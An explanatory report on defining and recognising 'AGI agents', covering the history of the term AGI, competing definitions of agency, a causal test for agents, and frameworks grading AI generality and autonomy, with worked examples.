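# AGI agents with only some human capabilities: how to define and recognise them

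## What "agent", "AGI" and "full human cognition" mean

An AGI agent is, roughly, an AI system that acts to pursue goals in several unrelated fields and matches people in some mental abilities but not all. An agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts on it toward a goal. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute both terms, and nobody has settled what the combination means, although systems that seem to fit the name are already in use.

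GPT-6 Astra, a model that the American company OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, shows the difficulty. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick had early access to the model and found that it could work on one job for days. His example was a web page on which visitors walk through the Library of Alexandria as it stood around 250 BC. The job combined programming, historical research, interaction design, storytelling and the arrangement of a great deal of content. The testing organisation ARC Prize tried the same model on unfamiliar puzzle games without giving it rules or aims, and the model developed a shorthand for tracking each game. On 96% of the levels it needed fewer moves than the median human tester. But it did not keep the shorthand after the game ended or carry any of it over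 to other tasks, whereas a person who had invented a useful notation would normally still remember it days later.

According to Huxiu, three OpenAI executives gave different answers within about ten days on whether such a system is AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company was not quite at AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put it 80% of the way there. Greg Brockman, the president, welcomed reporters to the AGI era but, when one asked whether this was a formal declaration, called AGI more of a spiritual concept. All three presumably knew what the model could do, so they probably disagreed more about what "AGI" means than about the model.

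### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the next word well. Given the words w₁ to wₜ, the model computes a probability P(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ) for every candidate next word (strictly, every "token", which may be only a piece of a word). Software picks a likely candidate, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Further training makes a useful answer the likely continuation of a question. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) explains that good prediction takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

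A model alone only produces text. It can write a command to delete a file, but it can't run the command. It also retains nothing between uses, because ordinary use doesn't change its weights. Its only record of the current task is the text that the surrounding software passes to it on each run.

That surrounding software is called the harness, and it lets the model act. The harness sends the model a text containing the goal, a list of available tools and everything that has happened so far. The model's output names one tool and the details for using it, in a format the harness recognises. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

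Suppose a shop owner writes that the invoicing program charges too much on discounted orders and asks for a repair. The model's first output is a request to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and returns one failure: an order of $100 with a 10% discount and 20% tax should come to $108, but the program gives $110. The second output requests a search for the word "discount", which finds one file. The third requests that file, which shows that the program adds tax to the full price before subtracting the $10 discount. The fourth is a corrected version of those lines, which the harness saves. The fifth is a request to run the tests again, and they all pass. The sixth is a short message to the owner that calls no tool, so the loop ends.

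People call this system an agent because it chose which file to open without being told, and its later steps depended on what it found in the earlier ones. Authors disagree about whether such a loop is enough to make something an agent. In a plain chat window with no tools, the same model could only have advised the owner on where to look. The classification therefore applies to the model together with its harness, and it is incomplete if it doesn't name the harness. Huxiu notes that scores on one set of problems differed by as much as 37 percentage points depending on the interface between model and test.

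The loop also explains how a system can work competently for days without forming lasting memories. During the invoice job, the growing text serves as a record. Once the job ends and the harness discards that text, the next job starts from the same model, which has learned nothing about this shop or its owner. A harness can save notes to a file and supply them later, but we have to test the system's abilities to find out how far such notes make up for missing long-term memory.

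### Where the term "AGI" came from

The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted machines that could think in a way comparable to people. This proved very hard. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction last updated in February 2026, describes how mainstream research gradually moved in the 1970s and 1980s to programs built for particular domains. "AI" came to mean this newer work, so researchers who still pursued the original goal needed a different name for it.

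The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" came from outside AI research. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) is about arms races, and specifically how self-replicating factories would affect the balance between great powers. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, offered it as a poster at the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His criterion was whether a machine could do work that now needs a person, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle.

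Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and a group of AI researchers arrived at the same phrase independently. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* recounts that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities. Their provisional title, "Real AI", was bound to annoy researchers whose work the book left out, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalled in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the phrase lacked pizzazz but was the best suggestion he received. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2006, although Goertzel remembered the year as 2005.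 A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, drew around 40 researchers in 2006, and annual conferences followed from 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he learned at the workshop how many AI researchers had such ambitions but kept quiet about them for fear of harming their reputations.

The new term marked a contrast. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, called most existing work "narrow AI": programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or proving theorems. Some of these programs were extremely successful. What they lacked was breadth. For a system that would roughly emulate human general intelligence, Pennachin and Goertzel listed five abilities:

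- solving problems without restriction to one domain, in the sense in which a human can;
- most probably, particular efficiency in some domains and contexts;
- using general and specialised abilities together;
- learning from the environment, from teachers and from other intelligent systems;
- becoming better at new types of problem with experience of them.

GPT-6 Astra's discarded shorthand is relevant to the requirement to improve with experience. The model clearly builds on what it discovers within a single game, but if it starts each new task from zero, it lacks much of what Pennachin and Goertzel wanted, however long it can work without help.

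However, the founders did not expect an AGI to be equally good at everything, and they did not think people were either. They pointed out that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but far more accurately when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Goertzel later conceded that "general" was an awkward word, since every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others. So on the founders' usage, uneven abilities alone do not disqualify a system.

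The meaning of "AGI" has since drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now use the term mean either superintelligence (AI well beyond human level) or consciousness. He distinguishes the level of an ability from its breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should learn and reason better than people do after reading far less than they have. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

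### Three meanings of "full human cognition"

People often sum up objections such as Bach's and Goertzel's by saying that current systems lack full human cognition. "Full human cognition" can mean at least three things, and evidence that settles whether a system has it in one sense may be irrelevant to the others.

"Full human cognition" can mean the whole range of human abilities. These include the cognitive functions Wang lists, such as learning, reasoning, decision making, problem solving, perceiving, acting and communicating. Performance tests provide the evidence that a system has full cognition in this sense. A system that cannot retain on Friday what it worked out on Monday lacks part of the range, regardless of how the rest of it works.

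"Full human cognition" can also mean the same inner processes, so that a machine would have to reach its answers the way people do. Wang observes that AGI projects copy human intelligence at different levels of description. Some reproduce the structure of the brain, and others reproduce outward behaviour, problem-solving capability, a set of cognitive functions, or general principles of rationality. He adds that the best route to one of these goals is usually a poor route to the others. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. According to Agüera y Arcas, linguistic and reasoning abilities are not so cleanly separated in a language model. If he is right, a model that equalled people on every test would still organise these abilities differently.

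Finally, the phrase can mean a mental life with goals of its own. The people who introduced the term "AGI" disagreed on this point. Pennachin and Goertzel described a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Gubrud wrote that his systems did not have to be conscious, or have any competence beyond what their application required. Goertzel avoided the older label "strong AI" partly because philosophers had attached it to a claim about machines having minds. The invoice agent pursued a goal, but the shop owner had set it, and the record of the run would not show whether the system wanted or felt anything. Researchers do not agree on any way to answer that question with performance tests.

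ACT-R is both a psychological theory of human thinking and a programming language for applying it. A researcher studying how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, can write an ACT-R program that follows the steps the theory ascribes to a human solver, then compare its results with those of real people. If the results match closely and the theory is sound, the program can fairly be said to use the same inner processes as people on that puzzle. But it has almost none of the range of human abilities. It cannot draft a letter or find a fault in an invoice, for example. Gubrud's imagined machine is the reverse case, because it could replace people across industry and war, but its inner processes need not resemble theirs at all. Saying that either one "lacks full human cognition" is true but nearly useless unless the speaker specifies whether the phrase refers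 to inner processes or to range of abilities.

### A working sense of "AGI agent"

Researchers disagree about what AGI means. In their introduction to a later volume on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel treat defining AGI precisely as part of the field's research. Wang himself concludes that, without a consensus on the definition, any claim that AGI has arrived is a personal opinion.

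Leaving "AGI" undefined has caused practical problems. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft once said that Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI, but the contract never clearly defined AGI. The companies added a second trigger in 2023, tied to profits of around $100 billion, and in 2025 they required independent experts to confirm any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the trigger with fixed dates, which both sides can verify. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030.

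In this report, an "AGI agent" is an agent that operates across several unrelated task domains and matches people in some cognitive abilities while measurably lacking others. A chess program does not qualify because it works in only one domain, and a language model without a harness does not qualify because it cannot act. A machine with every human ability would not qualify either, because it would have no measurable shortfall. This definition assumes that general intelligence comes in degrees, which is how some researchers already use the term. People who reserve "AGI" for a system that has crossed a human-level threshold will find the phrase contradictory. An ability counts as missing only when someone has named it and shown the shortfall, so that anyone classifying a system can check the claim.

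The working sense leaves a classifier with six questions. Their order matters, because each answer fixes what the next question is about.

1. Is the system an agent at all, and which model, harness and tools make it up?
2. How general is it? If the invoice agent can only repair code, it is a narrow agent, and the label "AGI agent" is already ruled out.
3. Which human abilities does it have, and which does it lack?
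4. How long can it work, and how much of that time without direction or approval from a person?
5. Is each apparent ability real, or does the system imitate it under the conditions of the test?
6. Is "agent" a fair word for a system with these gaps, or does it suggest a mind that nobody has shown to be there?

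## Deciding whether a system is an agent

Deciding whether a system is an agent means judging the model, the harness and the permissions, which are the actions the harness will carry out. "Is GPT-6 Astra an agent?" can't be answered as it stands, because Astra is only a model. With read-only access, the same model and loop that repaired the invoicing program could find the fault and describe the repair, but the program would go on overcharging customers. If the harness saved a file only after the shop owner approved the change, the system could make the repair, but the owner would share control. A company might sell all three versions under one product name.

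Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, treats language models with tools as a borderline case for this reason. Whether one counts as an agent depends heavily on how its developers connected the tools, and two systems of similar design can be classified differently because of how they are deployed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, accordingly specify that they assess ChatGPT-3.5 as a stand-alone chat program and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use. A usable record for the invoice agent would list the model and version, the harness, the tools, and the actions that need approval. If any of these changes, someone has to judge the system again.

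### What the definitions let in

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes an agent as "just something that acts", a line quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025). Their fuller 1995 definition covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat qualifies because it has a temperature sensor and a switch. So does a refund bot that reads a customer's message and pays out according to a fixed script. Bent attributes a much longer list of criteria to the same textbook, including persistence, adapting to change, and creating and pursuing goals, so a citation to "Russell and Norvig" doesn't show which standard a writer is using.

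Other definitions add conditions. For Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1997), an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time. It must act "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions must affect what it senses later. The thermostat affects its later readings, but it has its own agenda only if an aim built in by a designer counts. Michael Wooldridge (1999) avoided this problem by requiring only that a computer system act autonomously to meet its design objectives, so the refund bot clearly qualifies.

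Shavit and colleagues (2023) describe agentic systems as ones whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. This definition excludes the refund bot, because a programmer specified everything it does.

AI companies also define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which covers systems where language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A good refund script meets OpenAI's definition because it delivers the result the customer wants. Anthropic's definition is about who controls the process, so it excludes the script. It also excludes every system without a language model, including a robot that learned to navigate by trial and error. Bent objects that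 definitions of this kind leave out much of the research on agents.

### Scripts and models that choose their own steps

The refund bot's script might look up the order, refuse a refund if the order is more than 30 days old, pay if a newer order cost less than $100, and otherwise pass the case to an employee. If the developer adds a language model that reads each complaint and labels it "damaged", "late" or "other", the bot will handle messy messages better. But the program still determines what follows each label, and the developer could draw the complete flowchart before the first customer writes. Nobody could have drawn one in advance for the invoice agent, because its later steps depended on the results of earlier ones.

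Many products lie between the two. The software company LangChain's definition, quoted by Bent, requires only that a language model decide the control flow of an application. A system whose model just picks one of three fixed branches would qualify, even though a script decides everything else. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, describes a grey zone between prompting a model once, which clearly isn't an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps from a high-level instruction, which clearly is.

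Logs of repeated runs give some evidence of whether a system is an agent. Lassiter and Bent describe an agent that handles returns for an online shop and can confirm that an item has arrived, restock it and refund the customer. On some attempts it does all three, and on others it only refunds the customer. They collect measures of how much the choice and order of actions vary between attempts at the same job. Variation suggests that a model is choosing the steps, but a lack of variation shows little, because a reliable agent may find the same best route every time. Breaking something, for instance by making the order database return an error, is more informative. A script will then stop or follow whatever error branch its programmer wrote, while a model that directs its own steps may look for the order in the shop's email.

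A shop may well prefer the script for refunds, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that systems that only execute predefined workflows may need little oversight. They still call such systems agents, which shows how much use of the word varies even among people who study the distinction.

### Bent's requirements and dimensions

Bent, of Duke University, argues that the word "agent" has become too loose to be useful without further specification. She points to two papers from one AI conference, both with agents in the title. In one, several language models formed a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, programs learned by trial and error to play hide and seek and to hunt for treasure. Researchers base competing tests on their own understanding of "agent", so results are hard to compare. She notes that people working on public policy have already cited one advocacy group's own definition.

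In 1995, Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings joked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed their field just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed AI in general (quoted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, 2025). They warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". Thirty years later, Singapore's government conceded in its framework for governing agentic AI that there is still no consensus on what defines an agent, according to Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). Ng would rather keep the word inclusive, and Bent accepts that loose definitions leave researchers free to explore. That is a good reason to let researchers use the word loosely, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a particular system is an agent.

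Her own proposal starts with three minimum requirements. The system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through several planned steps and adjust them to circumstances. It must also maintain some representation of the state of its environment that influences its decisions and persists between interactions. Simple chatbots and basic classifiers don't meet these requirements. The invoice agent does if "between interactions" means between one tool call and the next. If it means between one job and the next, the agent fails unless its harness saves notes. Bent's example of a stateless system is a model that processes each input with no memory of the others, which favours the first reading.

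A system that meets the minimum is then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions of what Bent calls "agenticness", the degree to which it has the characteristics people associate with agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, which overlap with hers and include generality. In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent gathered existing measures for each of Bent's five dimensions.

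| Dimension | Bent's example at the lowest level | Bent's example at the highest level | A measure from Lassiter and Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A factory arm that picks up set parts | A household robot that cooks and cleans | Tool Dexterity Index: how well it chooses among its tools |
| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier that improves through periodic retraining | A traffic system that carries strategies from one district to another | Variance of results when it repeats a task |
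| Autonomy | A trading program that halts when its data look wrong | A factory controller that works around an unfamiliar breakdown | How often a supervisor has to step in |
| Goal-directed behaviour | A stock system that reorganises part of a warehouse | A tutor that turns "develop critical thinking skills" into changing lesson plans | Share of tasks in which it reaches the goal |
| Temporal coherence | A smart home that remembers recent settings | A research system that relates new results to failures months ago | Distance between its current internal state and a reference state |

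Bent doesn't add the levels up into a single score, which would hide the differences between them. For example, an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner reaches the intermediate level in autonomy, and also in temporal coherence because it stores maps and its cleaning history. It is at the threshold for environmental interaction and goals, and is weakest in learning because it doesn't improve with experience.

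Some of the measures are easy to apply. For the Tool Dexterity Index, an evaluator gives +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for overlooking a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that has ten opportunities, chooses well seven times, misuses a tool once and overlooks a better one twice scores (7 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The temporal measure is much harder to apply. It is the distance ‖sᵢ − s₀‖ between the system's internal state at each step and a fixed starting state, where each state is a long list of numbers. Someone who can only send messages to a commercial model has no access to those numbers.

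The measures also match the dimensions only loosely. Under learning and adaptation, Lassiter and Bent list the cost of each completed task, the reliability of results and the accuracy of the system's confidence. A system could do well on all of these without learning anything. The measure closest to learning, performance after a few examples minus performance with none, appears under goal-directed behaviour instead. They acknowledge a gap in temporal coherence and call for benchmarks of state awareness and memory. Those benchmarks would be especially useful for a system like Astra, which did not keep its invented shorthand after a game ended.

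The measures don't show whether a system is an agent. A scripted refund bot could get perfect scores for goal completion and human intervention by reaching its goal in every case and never needing a supervisor. The minimum requirements therefore have to come first. Even these need careful reading, since Bent rejects old rule-based expert systems partly because they don't learn, although learning isn't one of her three requirements. If it were, a language model whose weights never change in use might also be ruled out.

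### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental way to decide whether a system is an agent. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy (a rule connecting what it observes with what it does) if its actions had different effects. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit fits the definition of an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

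They demonstrate the method on a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of reaching the cheese are therefore:

- aiming right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
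- aiming left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So the mouse aims right. If the ice then becomes so slippery that the mouse goes where it intended only a quarter of the time, aiming right succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and aiming left with probability 0.70. If the mouse has enough trials to discover the change and starts aiming left, it has adapted its policy to the new effects of its actions and counts as an agent.

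In a further experiment to find out what the mouse wants, the experimenters change the setup so that its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to getting the cheese.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C in a room at 17°C. Its policy is to close a switch, which runs a heater, whenever the temperature is below 20°C. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep the switch closed however cold the room becomes, because its policy hasn't changed. A person who wanted a warm room would turn the cooler off. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent.

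By their definition, though, the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because that larger system adapts. Had the designers known that the switch would run a cooler, they would probably have built the thermostat to close the switch above 20°C instead. The same reasoning applies to most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished program, whose policy no longer changes, generally isn't.

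A language model in a harness is a harder case, and Kenton and colleagues did not discuss one. Suppose the command that saves a file now saves only a draft, and a separate command publishes it. The invoice agent makes its correction, reruns the tests and sees the same failure. If it investigates, finds the second command and uses it, its behaviour has clearly adapted to the new effects of its actions, but its weights have not changed. Whether it passes the test depends on how we define its policy. If the policy is the fixed model, which maps any text to a next step, then only the text has changed and the agent fails. It passes if the policy also includes everything the model has read so far, because that policy changed when the failure appeared.

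Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals only under five assumptions, including that every agent always chooses the best policy available to it. Real systems often don't, so a clumsy agent that fails to notice a change can look like a thermostat. The procedure also goes wrong when a person and a robot assistant share a single goal, because it assigns all their decisions to one agent. It may make a similar mistake with a coding agent and its user.

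### Why the answer depends on the frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that difficulties like this are unavoidable. Most of them are researchers at Google DeepMind, and one, Jonathan Richens, also worked on the causal test. They start from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. Checking each condition, they say, first requires a separate choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

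The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the boundary problem with the example of a person feeling their way with a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on the activity. Kenton and colleagues themselves pointed out that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the investigator includes in the causal model.

Goals are a worse test, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock on a hillside could have the goal of rolling down. The problem appears in mathematical form in reinforcement learning, when researchers try to infer from a system's behaviour which rewards it is pursuing. Any behaviour fits the solution in which every outcome is worth zero, because every action is then equally good. Researchers need an additional principle, such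 as a preference for simple explanations, to rule that solution out.

Whether a system adapts also depends on the frame. A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, so it adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The two descriptions of the invoice agent's policy differ on the same point.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work, but their case for each condition is persuasive. It implies that "the thermostat is not an agent" is incomplete without a frame of reference. The complete claim is that the device on the wall, considered without its designers, doesn't change its switching rule when the effect of the switch changes. Once we have specified the frame, we can test the claim by connecting the thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater and checking whether its rule changes.

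Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong for someone with a practical purpose. A shop owner deciding whether to leave the invoice agent alone overnight should draw the boundary around what will run overnight, which excludes the company that trained the model. An investigator asking why the system pursues a strange goal should include the training, and Kenton and colleagues think the creation process often belongs in the frame when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour. Abel and colleagues mention one candidate principle, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to choose the frame that best helps predict or explain what the system does. Two people who disagree about whether something is an agent should therefore compare their frames before arguing about the system.

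### Four systems under the criteria

In the table below, the boundary includes the system in use but not its makers. Kenton and colleagues gave the verdict on the thermostat under the causal test, and Bent gave the verdict on the chatbot under the minimum requirements. The other entries come from applying the wording of each criterion to the case. The coding agent is the one that repaired the invoicing program.

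| Criterion | Thermostat | Scripted refund bot | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a conversation is an environment | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser: pursues its own agenda over time | Only if the designer's aim counts as its own | Doubtful | Doubtful | Only if the user's aim counts as its own |
| Wooldridge: acts autonomously to meet design objectives | Yes, if a computer controls it | Yes | Doubtful, since it can only reply | Yes |
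| Shavit and colleagues: works toward goals, with behaviour not specified in advance | No | No | No, it only answers messages | Yes |
| OpenAI: independently accomplishes tasks for the user | Yes, loosely | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Anthropic: a language model directs its own process and tools | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bent: lasting effect, planned goals, awareness of state | No, it doesn't plan | No, it doesn't plan | No, it has no lasting effect | Yes, within one job |
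| Kenton and colleagues: adapts when its actions have different effects | No | No | Possibly | Yes, if its policy includes the text it has read |

The chatbot is marked "possibly" because it can adapt to the effects of its replies, even though it can't affect anything beyond the conversation. If it is told that software will read its answers aloud to a blind user, so that tables are useless, it will probably write sentences instead. This report concerns systems that do work in the world, so passing the causal test is not enough to make something an agent in the sense that matters here. A reasonable standard combines the criteria. It requires a system to be able to change something outside the conversation, choose its next step in light of earlier results, keep track of its goal until the job ends, and change course when its actions stop having their usual effects. Of the four systems, only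 the coding agent meets this standard.

People commonly miss such a standard in one of two ways. One is to count everything that reacts as an agent. The broken thermostat shows how easily we find a goal in something once we look for one. Under Russell and Norvig's wide definition, thermostats, refund bots and coding agents are all agents. That works in a textbook that uses one vocabulary for many machines, but a buyer who hears that a product "is an agent" learns almost nothing about whether it will cope with a case its programmer didn't foresee.

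The other error is to require human traits. Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency, which requires autonomy, responsiveness, initiative and the ability to interact with other agents, from a stronger one that adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some early definitions even required an agent to be benevolent or never knowingly communicate anything false, a standard many people don't meet. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly don't require humanlike mental states, since a robot can find its way around a room without having beliefs about it that resemble a person's. Requiring complete independence is also too strict. One well-known scale reserves the word "agent" for fully autonomous AI, but Lassiter and Bent remark that this departs from the historical meaning and that most AI agents aren't fully autonomous. Most employees aren't fully autonomous either, since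 they need approval for large purchases, but they still do the work themselves.

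## Telling a general agent from a narrow one

The coding agent counts as an agent, but repairing one invoicing program is no evidence that it can do any other kind of work. To find out, we have to measure its generality, the range of task domains in which it reaches a stated level of performance. We have to measure generality separately from skill. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the world's best players of the board game Go but couldn't play draughts. A child who plays Go badly is far less skilled at it than AlphaGo but far more general, because the child can also read a menu, settle an argument and learn a card game in ten minutes.

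We easily confuse general and narrow agents because a person's skill at one task is evidence of broader ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which they could have applied to many other things. A chess program gets its skill from its designers, who may have written the strategy in or supplied more practice games than a person could play in a lifetime. Chollet therefore attributes the general intelligence to the designers rather than the program.

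### The Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified AI systems in a matrix, with rows for levels of performance and columns for narrow and general systems. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

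| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, as it was in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
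| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None in 2023 |

In the paper's fifth version, Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 "Exceptional". They placed AlphaGo at that level and its successor AlphaZero one level higher, though they call these placements approximate. AlphaZero taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, but it stays in the narrow column however well it plays, because three board games are still a clearly scoped set of tasks.

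The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so English writing is judged against people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues thought the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the models Emerging AGI overall. Those models are now three years old, but it is still true that excellent results on a few tasks don't raise a system's general level.

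The word "most" is the weak point, because the matrix doesn't specify which tasks count, how many a system must master, or whether some are compulsory. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on 80 of 100 tasks is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging one if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues declined to set a number. They expected a very high percentage but not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

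It is easier to show that a system isn't general than that it is, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Morris and colleagues wanted claims of generality to be tested with a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding new tasks. Once a system passes nearly all of these, any remaining failures are probably too unusual to matter in practice.

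### Generality in degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept the matrix as a starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. Two columns can't show that a system that drives a car is broader than AlphaGo but much less broad than a person. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use six grades.

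| Grade | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | Nothing in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks that share a structure and a type of objective, such as board games |
| G.3 | Tasks in different domains that call on different cognitive abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones |
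| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | The entire suite of human cognitive tasks |

Generality is one of four dimensions in what they call an agentic profile. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment, and it depends partly on which environment that is. An agent with limited powers rates E.1 in a simulation, E.2 if it acts through people and E.3 if it acts directly on the physical world. Goal complexity runs from a single goal with a direct route (GC.1) to goals that the agent generates for itself (GC.5). They worked out profiles for four systems:

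| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but people start its games and deal with technical problems, so its autonomy is only intermediate. Its actions affect only a simulated board. Its one goal is to win, though winning takes a complicated sequence of moves.

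ChatGPT-3.5 gives advice, translates and writes code, so it is much more general. However, a person has to start each task and check the answer, and it affects the world only through what people do with its replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets the same grade for generality. Its tools and stronger reasoning let it carry out long sequences of actions, operate a computer and coordinate several objectives, but these abilities count in other parts of the profile.

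The Waymo car's grades equal or exceed Claude's on everything except generality. It drives without a human at the controls, its mistakes can be irreversible, and it balances safety, speed and comfort in changing traffic. But it can only drive, and no amount of autonomy makes up for that. It is therefore not closer than Claude to being an AGI agent, even though its four grades add up to 14 and Claude's to 13.

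ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and the models in use in October 2026 can do much more. The profiles are still useful as worked examples, but their grades don't apply to current products with similar names.

### Where narrow ends

On this scale, an AGI agent is graded G.3 or G.4. It has to work across several unrelated domains, which separates G.3 from G.2, and it has to lack some human abilities, which rules out G.5.

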